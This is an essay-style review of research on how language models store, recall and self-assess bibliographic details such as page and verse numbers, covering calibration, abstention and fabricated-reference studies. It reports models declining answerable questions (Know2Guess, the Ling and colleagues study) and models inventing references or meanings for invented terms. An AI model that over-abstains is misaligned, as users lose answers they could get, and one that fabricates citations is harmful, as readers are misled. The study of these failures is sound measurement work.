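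Verse numbers should be easier for models than page numbers. They usually appear beside the text, stay much the same across editions, and accompany quotations in sermons and commentaries. The evidence so far consists of scattered errors. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) records a chatbot that cited the Quran's "There is no compulsion in religion" as 2:62 instead of 2:256. Another answer cited "To you your religion, to me mine" as 29:46, although it comes from chapter 109. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), models often named a collection of hadith (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds) without giving the book, chapter or number. The models may not have known these details, or may have left them out.

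Recognizing a text also doesn't mean a model will connect it with its verse number. In Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, the clocks stop at 1:17, which scholars link to Revelation 1:17. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026) reports that three models missed the link or hedged, though all three found every biblical allusion in a set of newly written passages. The models weren't asked for a biblical reference and had to notice it themselves, so they might still have known the verse.

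### A test with matched editions

A direct test could use 30 books, each in two editions that the tester has in hand. For every book, the tester would write five questions of each of these kinds:

- a passage with the same wording in both editions, which the model has to continue
- a passage whose wording differs, which it has to continue up to and past the change
- the title of a numbered chapter
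- the page on which a chapter begins in a named edition
- a question about the plot or argument

That gives 750 questions, or 150 of each kind. If the questions were independent, a score of 50% on one kind would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Answers about the same book tend to be right or wrong together, so the real margin is larger, and adding books would reduce it more than adding questions about the same books. As with papers, the sample should range from famous books to ones published after the training cutoff.

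In the first edition of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), for example, which has three volumes, the creature comes to life in the fourth chapter of the first volume. In her revised edition of 1831, this happens in chapter 5. A model that answers "chapter 5" to a question about the 1818 edition has given the right chapter for the wrong edition. For the wording questions, small changes between editions are better than famous ones, because a model could have learned the famous ones from a study guide.

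With an open model, the tester can also compare the two wordings directly. If *c* is the text before the change, and A and B are the two versions, then

s = log₂ P(A | c) − log₂ P(B | c)

is positive when the model favors A. This would show whether Llama gives the newer Hagrid line any substantial probability. A shorter or more natural phrase has an advantage, however, so the tester should subtract the value of *s* from a model that can't recite the book. Pythia-12B is a candidate for *Harry Potter*, since Cooper and colleagues measured its coverage at 0.4%.

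The page questions need a baseline too, because a model can estimate where a chapter begins. If a 304-page book has 17 chapters of equal length, chapter nine begins after 8/17 of the pages, on about page 144. The tester can make this estimate for every chapter and check whether the model's answers are closer to the true page numbers than the estimates are.

| What the model has stored | Shared wording | Wording that differs | Chapter titles | Starting pages |
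|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one edition | Exact | That edition's version, whichever the question names | Exact if its copies included them | Near the estimate |
| Text of both editions, linked to their names | Exact | Changes with the edition named | Exact if its copies included them | Near the estimate |
| Text and page numbers of one edition | Exact | That edition's version | Probably exact | Exact for that edition only |
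| Gist only | Paraphrase | Neither version reliably | Suitable but invented | Near the estimate |

A model could also have learned chapter titles or page numbers from reviews and citations without storing the book's text. It would then do well on questions about those details but badly at continuing the text.

The tester should check each answer against the edition named in the question first, then against other editions. A line of dialogue that matches an older printing word for word is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a matching page number easily could be. Suppose a model can narrow a chapter's start to a range of 20 pages, and ten printings begin the chapter on ten different pages in that range. A random guess from those 20 pages would match one of the printings half the time.

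## Telling a stored detail from a guess

A model that gives the right page number may have recalled it, worked it out or guessed it. If it gives the wrong number, it may not have stored the right one, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. One answer to one question isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished many of them by testing each fact in several ways.

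### Encoding a fact and knowing it

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The researchers gave a model the article's text before Paterson's name and checked whether it supplied the name. They also gave it the same text with the last sentence turned into a question, because chatbots may not continue a passage in the expected way.

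They then asked four questions without supplying the article's text. Two were differently worded requests for the bassist's name, and the other two were reverse questions about which band Paterson formed.

The model answered each prompt eight times, with some randomness in the output. The grade for a prompt *q* is

g(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if g(*q*) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts that include the article's text. It knows the fact if g(*q*) is above 0.5 for all four of the other questions. Models answered those four both with and without thinking, the text that a model can produce before its answer. They took the encoding tests only without thinking, so that they had less chance to work out the answer.

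These results sort facts into five profiles. The last three columns give each profile's share of the facts for three of the models.

| Profile | Encodes it | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
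| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

The full test covered 2,150 facts and 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. But without thinking, Gemini failed to recall about 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%.

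Increasing model size improved encoding more than recall. Encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to retrieve.

In models that their developers had trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but didn't know directly. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

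- Thinking makes answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck.
- It lets the model infer the answer from other facts.
- It helps the model retrieve the fact itself.

More varied guessing might turn eight wrong answers into six wrong and two right, but it wouldn't make a model right nearly every time. The models trained to think became right more consistently, which counts against varied guessing as the explanation. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to think, answered more questions correctly at least once but became less consistent, so some of their gains were probably luck. Inference is harder to exclude, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues favor retrieval because their questions need only one step.

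### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would therefore encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), despite being equally good at every test. Real results for the same fact tend to be correlated, which makes this effect smaller, but comparing the two headline rates still exaggerates the recall problem.

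A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answer as the encoding tests. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. It therefore still failed to recall about 17% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction, about half the headline figure of 35% under the full definition.

The difficulty with reverse questions largely disappeared when Calderon and colleagues gave the models four options to choose from. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. So a model may recognize the name of Paterson's band without being able to produce it.

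In 104 comparisons between questions that followed the article's wording and more conversational versions, the researchers found no significant effect of rewording. A tester with a limited budget will probably learn more by changing the direction of a question or the context around it than by rephrasing it.

### What this changes for rare facts

A model can fail to recall a rare fact it has encoded, although researchers have usually attributed errors about rare facts to the model never having learned them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

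Multiplying these rates shows that Gemini directly recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, it would still have directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts. Storage therefore accounts for about three points of the 24-point gap, and retrieval accounts for the rest. Thinking helped more with rare facts, narrowing the recall gap from 21 points to 12.5.

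The older explanation, that models get rare facts wrong because they never stored them, still holds for small models, which encoded far fewer rare facts than popular ones. In large models, a fact that appeared rarely in training seems to be harder to retrieve as well as less likely to be stored. A large model's wrong answer about an obscure paper is therefore weaker evidence than it once seemed that the model never stored the detail.

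### From Wikipedia to page numbers

The method can also be used on bibliographic details, but the 95–98% figure almost certainly doesn't apply to them. Even the rare facts in the test come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers tend to include in training data and other websites often copy. Most page numbers appear far less often, and Calderon and colleagues didn't draw facts from the articles' reference lists.

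The encoding test may also give credit for some guesses. A model sees about 100 words of the article before it answers, and in the example those words narrow the missing name to a bassist in Glasgow in 1985. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard facts that seemed guessable, but they did not compare the results with those of a model that had never seen the articles. A page number is harder to guess because the title, authors and volume barely narrow it down.

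Page numbers might have a wider recall gap than Wikipedia facts. A musician's name appears in reviews, interviews and album notes, but a page number nearly always appears inside a reference. A model may therefore produce the number only when the prompt looks like a reference. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

### One page number through the five profiles

Lewis and colleagues' 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which begins on page 9459 of NeurIPS volume 33, can serve as an example.

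| Task | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the entry | The printed reference, cut off just before the page numbers | 9459 |
| Question with the entry | The same cut-off reference, followed by "On which page does this paper begin?" | 9459 |
| Direct question | "On which page of NeurIPS volume 33 does this paper begin?", with the title | 9459 |
| Reverse question | "Which paper begins on page 9459 of NeurIPS volume 33?" | The title |
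| Choice | The direct question with four page numbers to choose from | 9459 |

Suppose a model completes the entry with 9459 in seven of eight attempts, so it has encoded the number. When asked directly, it answers 9459 twice and gives six different wrong numbers, so its grade is 0.25 and it doesn't know the number without thinking. With thinking, it gets both wordings of the direct question right six times out of eight, but it never names the paper when asked the reverse question. Under the original definition, this case is a recall failure.

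If the model had also passed the reverse questions with thinking, its profile would be recall with thinking. If it had passed all four questions without thinking, its profile would be direct recall. If it had never produced 9459, its profile would be encoding failure. Inference without encoding should be very rare, because nothing else about the paper implies its first page. If it did occur, the most likely reason would be that the cut-off reference followed a citation style the model had rarely seen, and the tester should try the other common styles.

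A tester can also reverse the question by giving the detail and asking for the work. People rarely look up a paper by its first page, so requiring a model to do so would count almost every page number as a recall failure. The same requirement is reasonable for court decisions, because lawyers use "347 U.S. 483" almost as a second name for *Brown v. Board of Education*. The tester should report direct and reverse results separately so that papers and court decisions can be compared.

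A model that works out a volume number from the year in the cut-off reference would appear to have stored that number. Completing a reference is therefore evidence of storage only for details that can't be worked out from the earlier fields.

The tester should also count refusals differently. Calderon and colleagues excluded them when calculating grades, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a perfect grade. This mattered little in their test, where refusals and other unmarkable answers were rare, but it could matter a lot for page numbers.

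### Learning a fact without learning its wording

A model that completes a reference may have memorized only a string of text. Researchers have trained models on material they control to see how learning a fact differs from learning the text around it.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about each in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They mixed these documents into ordinary web text at a rate of 5% and continued training several Llama and Gemma models on the mixture. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about the events, leaving out those that GPT-4o could answer without reading the documents. Accuracy rose within the first 500 training steps, before the models had seen the documents five times and well before the strongest models could recite the endings of all the documents. The models could therefore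 get better at answering questions about the documents without first memorizing them word for word.

The reverse happened with models trained on fact sheets, which GPT-4o had prepared for each event as structured lists of its people, places and other details. These models soon memorized most of the sheets but improved the least on the questions. Reference lists also present compact details in a fixed order, so a model might complete a reference and still fail a direct question about it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because training included only 66 sheets, and the models saw each one many more times than they saw any ordinary document.

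It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of training, and accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on the rest. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's inventions look like, and the documents may have overlapped more than intended. A bibliographic test has the same problem if a model has learned what references in a field usually look like, so the test needs to include works the model can't have seen.

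Earlier, Huang and colleagues made such a comparison in their experiments on Pythia models by also training a copy without the inserted passages. That copy correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other model seemed to have memorized. The researchers also examined passages that a larger Pythia model could reproduce although they seemed very rare in its training data. Of these, 54% followed a template, 21% were variants of other texts, 17% continued a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined common phrases.

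Much of a reference follows a template, so a correct journal name or correct punctuation isn't evidence that a model has memorized the entry. A tester could give the same cut-off reference to a model trained before the paper came out, to see how much a model can fill in without having seen the entry. Huang and colleagues also found that models usually memorized less of a passage when its tokens were in random order. Arbitrary numbers may be hard to learn for a similar reason, but the study measured passages of many tokens and didn't test facts.

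### What survives when a model can't recite

Some developers prevent models from reciting their training text, which makes it possible to test whether the models retain facts without the exact wording. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed the usual training so that the model learns nothing from predicting a chosen fraction of the tokens. A calculation on the preceding words selects these tokens, so the program skips the same ones whenever a passage recurs. When the model later reproduces the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its text diverge from the original.

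Small chances of error add up over a long passage. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99.9% will recite 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token, and gives the correct one a probability of 95%, that figure falls to 1%. Over 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%.

In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. The model memorized 84 of the articles under standard training and none under the modified training. After the modified training, its continuations were still close to the originals in meaning, scoring 75% on an automatic measure, compared with 97% after standard training and 5% for a model that hadn't seen the articles. That measure doesn't show whether the names and dates were right. An experiment with a smaller model and a more realistic training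 mixture gives better evidence, because adding Wikipedia articles improved the model's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions as much under the modified training as under standard training.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, used a version of this method to train Apertus, a family of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data up to 128 times each. When given the start of a passage, the models wrote continuations whose average overlap with the original text was about 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was the same for passages the models had never seen.

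After Hernández-Cano and colleagues set aside repetitive text, only 22 of 10,672 passages scored 0.7 or more, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works exist online in many slightly different versions. A changed line break alters which tokens the program skips, so a model can learn from one version what it missed in another. Tables and contents pages also scored highly, but the researchers attribute this mostly to learned templates. A tester who asks for chapter titles should therefore check the exact titles, since an answer can overlap heavily with a contents page and still get the titles wrong.

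The Apertus models still have general factual knowledge. On knowledge tests, the smaller model averaged 56.9%, against 53.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger one averaged 58.9%, well below the 66.7% of Llama 3.1 70B. These differences can't be attributed to the training method, because the models also differ in their data and languages, and there is no version of Apertus with standard training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) provides a matched comparison. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 for overlap on most passages with standard training and below 0.4 with the modified method. The two methods gave comparable results on general tests.

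None of these tests asked for details as arbitrary as page numbers, but there is reason to expect most of those to survive too. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* skipped one token in 50. At that rate, there is a 92% chance (0.98⁴) that no token in a four-token page range is skipped. Apertus uses the preceding 50 tokens to decide whether to skip a token, so a number skipped in one citation style may be kept in another.

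### Checks against guessing

Comparing accuracy with the guess rate gives an estimate of how many details a model has stored. If it has stored a share *s* of them and guesses the rest with a success rate of *r*, its accuracy will be *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*, and therefore

*s* = (*a* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If a model gets 60 of 100 publication years right and would guess a year correctly one time in three, it has stored about 40 of them. If it gets 60 of 100 first pages right, it has stored about 60, because a guessed page number is almost never correct. These estimates hold only if the model guesses whenever it can't recall the answer, and they don't show which individual answers were guesses.

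Changing the details that identify a work can help show whether a model recalled or guessed an individual answer. *Beyond Math* replaced the names of characters in well-known stories, which cut models' accuracy on some tasks by up to 45%. People's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the tasks could still be solved from the text. For a bibliographic test, the tester could invent a paper on the same topic as the real one, with a different title and authors, and ask for its year. If the model also answers 2020 for the invented paper, the topic alone may explain its correct answer for the real one.

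Multiple-choice options must be close enough to the right answer that a rough idea isn't enough. A choice between 9459, 12, 300 and 25,000 mostly tests knowledge of the volume's length. Better wrong options are the first pages of three papers printed near the Lewis paper. Because these are also real first pages, the model can't succeed just by picking a familiar number. With four options, guessing gets 25% right on average, and the chance of guessing at least 33 of 100 questions correctly is under 5%. The tester should shuffle the options, because models may choose one position more often than others.

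Asking the same question repeatedly shows whether the answers scatter or settle on one value. If a model were choosing at random among 1,000 plausible pages, it would give the right one at least once in eight attempts only 0.8% of the time. With ten equally plausible years, it would do so 57% of the time. Even one or two right page numbers in eight therefore suggest that the model has stored the detail, although it would fail under Calderon and colleagues' rule, which requires more than half the answers to be right. For years, the rule can be too easy to pass, because a model that always gives the most common year will pass whenever that year is right.

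When a model repeatedly gives the same wrong value, it may have stored a misprint, a different pagination or another paper's page number. It may instead be giving a default answer, as GPT-4 may have done when it repeatedly named the same wrong Supreme Court justice. If the same value turns up for many unrelated works, it is probably a default.

For the Lewis paper, comparing repeated answers with repeated completions of the printed entry would point to different explanations.

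| Answers to the direct question | Completions of the entry | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 9459 | Mostly 9459 | Stored and easy to recall | Ask the reverse question |
| Scattered | Mostly 9459 | Stored but hard to recall | Ask again with thinking |
| Mostly one wrong number | The same wrong number | Another printing, a misprint or a default | Search for the number and try other papers |
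| Scattered | Scattered | Not stored, or stored very weakly | Offer near-miss options |

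## Asking the model whether it knows

The checks so far depend on an answer key, which someone asking a chatbot for a reference doesn't have. That person needs the model to indicate which of the details it gives are reliable. A tester can look for this ability in five main ways, shown here with the paper by Lewis and colleagues.

| Method | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that 9459 is the right first page?" | One extra number per answer | Often too high on hard questions, and usually a round number |
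| Repeated yes-or-no questions | "Does this paper begin on page 9459?", ten times | Ten very short answers | Some models lean towards yes |
| Agreement among repeated answers | "On which page does this paper begin?", in several separate sessions | Several full answers and a way to compare them | A repeated mistake looks like knowledge |
| Permission to abstain | The same question, plus "If you don't know, say so" | Almost nothing | The wording changes how often the model abstains |
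| Internal signals | Measurements of the model's internal activity as it reads the question | Access to the parameters, and labelled examples | Unavailable to outsiders for most commercial models |

### Direct and indirect questions

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tried two of these methods on references. They wanted to find out whether a model could detect that it had made up a reference without using a search engine.

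The researchers picked 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked six models for the titles of five existing references on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and counted it as real if the search returned anything. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with Bing on all 100, and the other three on 99 each. By the Bing test, GPT-4 had made up 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. The rates for the three Llama 2 models ranged from 66.2% to 76.7%.

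The model was asked directly whether a reference existed, in three wordings. The first contained only the question, the second added that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also listed other references for comparison. The model answered each wording ten times, with some randomness in the output, and the score was the share of yes answers.

The indirect question was who wrote the work. The model answered it in three separate sessions, then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The average overlap was the score. The idea came from police detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open-ended questions. In the researchers' example, a model says yes when asked whether *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey* exists, but attributes it to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and to Anup Rao and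 Amir Yehudayoff in another.

Agrawal and colleagues measured how often a real title scored higher than a made-up one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the simplest direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. The indirect question did best for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but averaging both kinds did better than either alone for every model. Neither kind worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model. The researchers concluded that models have some information about which references are real but don't fully use it when writing references, so a different way of generating text might reduce fabrication.

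The experiment cost $412 at 2023 prices, including $75 for the searches. Checking each GPT-4 title by every method cost about seven cents, which is cheap for a test, but the researchers considered the approach too expensive for everyday use.

The indirect question failed when a made-up title resembled a real one. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method could also reject a real work if the model recognizes the title but can't name its authors.

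### A familiar work with an unknown page

Agreement on the authors shows that a model is familiar with a work, or with one like it, but not whether it has stored the page numbers. In Niimi's test, for example, GPT-4.1 correctly named the Lewis paper's first six authors but got the pages wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues suggested adding questions about the year and venue, but noted that papers with several versions would cause problems. A model that gives the preprint's year in one session and the journal version's in another would seem inconsistent even though both answers are right.

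Asking for the page number in several sessions is more relevant, but it doesn't solve the problem either. A model might give 945 as the first page of the Lewis paper in all ten of ten sessions and still be wrong, perhaps because of a misprint or a default answer. A tester therefore has to collect a measure of confidence for each field and compare it with the answer key.

### Discrimination between works and within a work

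In such a test, the model first fills in every field of a record. It then rates how likely each answer is to be right, with a new session for each field so that it can't copy a rating from one field to the next.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, the tester pairs each right answer with each wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. If each pair compares the same field in two works, the result shows whether confidence is higher for works the model recalls well. If each pair compares two fields of one work, the result shows whether confidence is higher for the details the model has right.

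Here is an invented example with four works, in which the model gives the same confidence to every field of a work.

| Work | Confidence in each field | First author | Venue | Year | First page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B | 70% | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | 40% | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Comparing the same field in different works gives ten pairs: three for first authors, four for venues and three for years. The right answer has the higher confidence in all ten, so discrimination between works is a perfect 1.0. There are also ten pairs within works: three in A, four in B and three in C. All are ties, so discrimination within works is 0.5, the level of chance.

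A tester who pooled all 16 answers would miss this. The six right answers and ten wrong ones make 60 pairs, and the right answers score 50 out of 60, or 0.83. Despite this seemingly good score, the model would give a reader who asked about Work A a wrong page number with 95% confidence.

Only the comparison within works can show that a model knows which details it holds exactly, but a model could also do well on it by following a general rule. If it always gave 90% confidence for first authors, 70% for venues, 40% for years and 10% for pages, whatever the work, its score within these four works would be perfect. It would have learned that page numbers are hard without learning which ones it had stored.

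To rule this out, the tester can look for pairs of works with opposite errors. Suppose the model gets the year right and the venue wrong for Work E, and the reverse for Work F. If confidence, *c*, depended only on how famous the work is and how hard the field is, the gap between year and venue would be the same for both works. If the model knows which details it has stored, then

*c*(E, year) − *c*(E, venue) > *c*(F, year) − *c*(F, venue)

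If the model's confidence is 80% and 50% for Work E, and 40% and 60% for Work F, the left side is 30 points and the right side is −20, so the inequality holds. Across many such pairs, it should hold about half the time by chance alone. Gaps tend to shrink as confidence approaches 0 or 100%, so the two works should have similar average confidence. The four works in the table contain no opposite errors because their fields fail in the same order. A real sample may need to be large to contain enough opposite errors.

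### What models report about their own answers

Models often say they know an answer, which can make their self-knowledge look better than it is. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate sessions, whether they knew the answers. They then compared each report with the model's answer to that question.

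| Model | Answered correctly | Said it knew | Report matched result | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

Each model's reports would have matched its results slightly or much more often if it had said yes every time. Gemini's reports, for example, would have matched 92.7% of the time. The last column, d′, corrects for a habit of saying yes or no:

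d′ = z(share of right answers the model said it knew) − z(share of wrong answers it said it knew)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means chance performance. A model that says it knows 69% of the answers it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1. Gemini had the most matching reports but the lowest d′. Claude was more cautious, but it answered correctly 82% of the time after saying it didn't know. All three models now have successors.

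Park and colleagues also trained small open models to report more accurately whether they knew an answer. They made random changes to a model's parameters, scored each altered copy, and moved the parameters towards those of the best-scoring copies. A copy earned two points for a right answer it labelled as known, one for any answer it labelled as unknown, and none for a wrong answer it labelled as known. Giving wrong answers on purpose couldn't raise a copy's score, because a wrong answer never earned more than a right one with the same label.

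The training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which told the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. The model's choice to answer or abstain matched the result 78.1% of the time, up from 59.9%.

Another experiment tested whether the models were only recognizing familiar subjects. Park and colleagues first trained a smaller Qwen model on half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' dataset about invented events. They then trained it to report whether it knew ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had not been trained to report on them. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model draws on its own knowledge. But the model had learned the answers together with the questions,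 so it could have predicted that it knew an answer just by recognizing the question.

A bibliographic version could avoid this by training a model on invented records, each missing one randomly chosen field. The model would be equally familiar with every work's title, and no field would be missing more often than the others. If the model's confidence were still lower for the missing fields, familiarity with the work couldn't explain the difference.

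A confidence percentage gives more information than a yes or no, but models tend not to adjust it enough as their chance of being right changes. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on tasks ranging from science trivia to law-school logic problems. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age. They were 34.2% confident of being within one year, but the actual probability was 9.6%. They were 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, and the actual probability was 92.0%. None of these models is newer than mid-2025.

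The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports on that task, compared with 61.1% for models that reason before answering. Rounding would often give several fields of a work the same confidence and could hide small differences between them. The probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer are rarely round numbers, but developers don't always release them. These probabilities are also unreliable when the model has reasoned first, because its reasoning may already state the answer.

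Another drawback of yes-or-no questions about a specific candidate is that models can often recognize an answer they can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could pick out the right answer before they could supply it. When the researchers later taught them a different answer, the models supplied the new one but accepted both.

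They found similar behavior in larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were also more likely to accept a wrong song for a position in the weekly music chart if that song had held the position a week earlier or later.

A model that accepts 9459 as the first page of the Lewis paper therefore may be unable to produce that number. For a paper with a preprint and a journal version, the model may accept both years, and both may be right. The tester should offer the model each true detail and a plausible false one in separate sessions, then compare how often it accepts each.

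### Permission to abstain

Telling a model that it may abstain is the easiest method, but the way the prompt offers this choice can change the result. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on whether conclusions followed from given statements. Adding "Unknown" to the options "True" and "False" lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding it to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect. Random words such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect as "Unknown", and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

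Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers concluded that they could answer but had denied it. But guessing would get 50% right, so the models probably solved only about a third of these questions and guessed the rest. Most of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable. The questions were also logic puzzles, so the effect on recalling page numbers could be larger or smaller.

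Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, found that wording had a large effect on factual questions too. They tested nine open models, with up to 24 billion parameters, on 1,080 questions. Of these, 213 were unanswerable because they concerned invented things, combined real-sounding details without support or left out necessary information. Llama-3-8B abstained on 11.3% of the unanswerable questions with the standard instructions and on 72.8% with a shorter version, while its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 41.4% to 37.5%.

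The results also show why a tester has to count unnecessary abstentions. Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on 36.0% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B did much better overall, abstaining on 92.5% of the unanswerable questions and 5.6% of the answerable ones.

The newest commercial models differ just as widely in how often they abstain. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by the model evaluation company Artificial Analysis, awards a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, at 67 out of 100, with 79% of its answers right. It must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right, and left about 9% unanswered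 or only partly answered.

At its medium setting, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. But its net score was no higher than 64, the third-best result, so it got at most about two-thirds of the questions right. It declined nearly all the others, though it might have answered some of them correctly if it had tried. A model can also get a low rate of wrong answers by declining almost everything. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with only about a billion parameters.

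Net scores have risen quickly. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, with 33, and GPT-5.5 scored 20. Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these. A model can raise its net score by learning more facts or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong, and the rise combines both. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the scoring rule implies that it answered about 37% incorrectly.

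### Invented works

Testing a model with invented works requires no answer key, but the form of the question still matters. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created 62,411 terms and names, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that didn't appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

Six widely used open models treated these invented terms as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The gap was wider for some newer commercial models. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% of a sample of invented terms as real but gave meanings for 41.6%. A question about a paper's first page assumes that the paper exists, just as a question about a term's meaning assumes that the term exists. A tester who asks only "Does this paper exist?" would probably underestimate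 how often a model will supply a page number for an invented paper.

Larger models were sometimes more likely to make up an answer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave a meaning for 50.9% of the invented terms it was asked about, compared with 26.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Jung and Gonen suggest that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones. Models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain on rare ones. Across combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the correlation between the two abstention rates was 0.777, compared with 0.306 for invented and common concepts. A bibliographic test still needs both invented and rare real papers, because abstaining is always right for an invented paper but may hide a detail that the model has stored about a real one.

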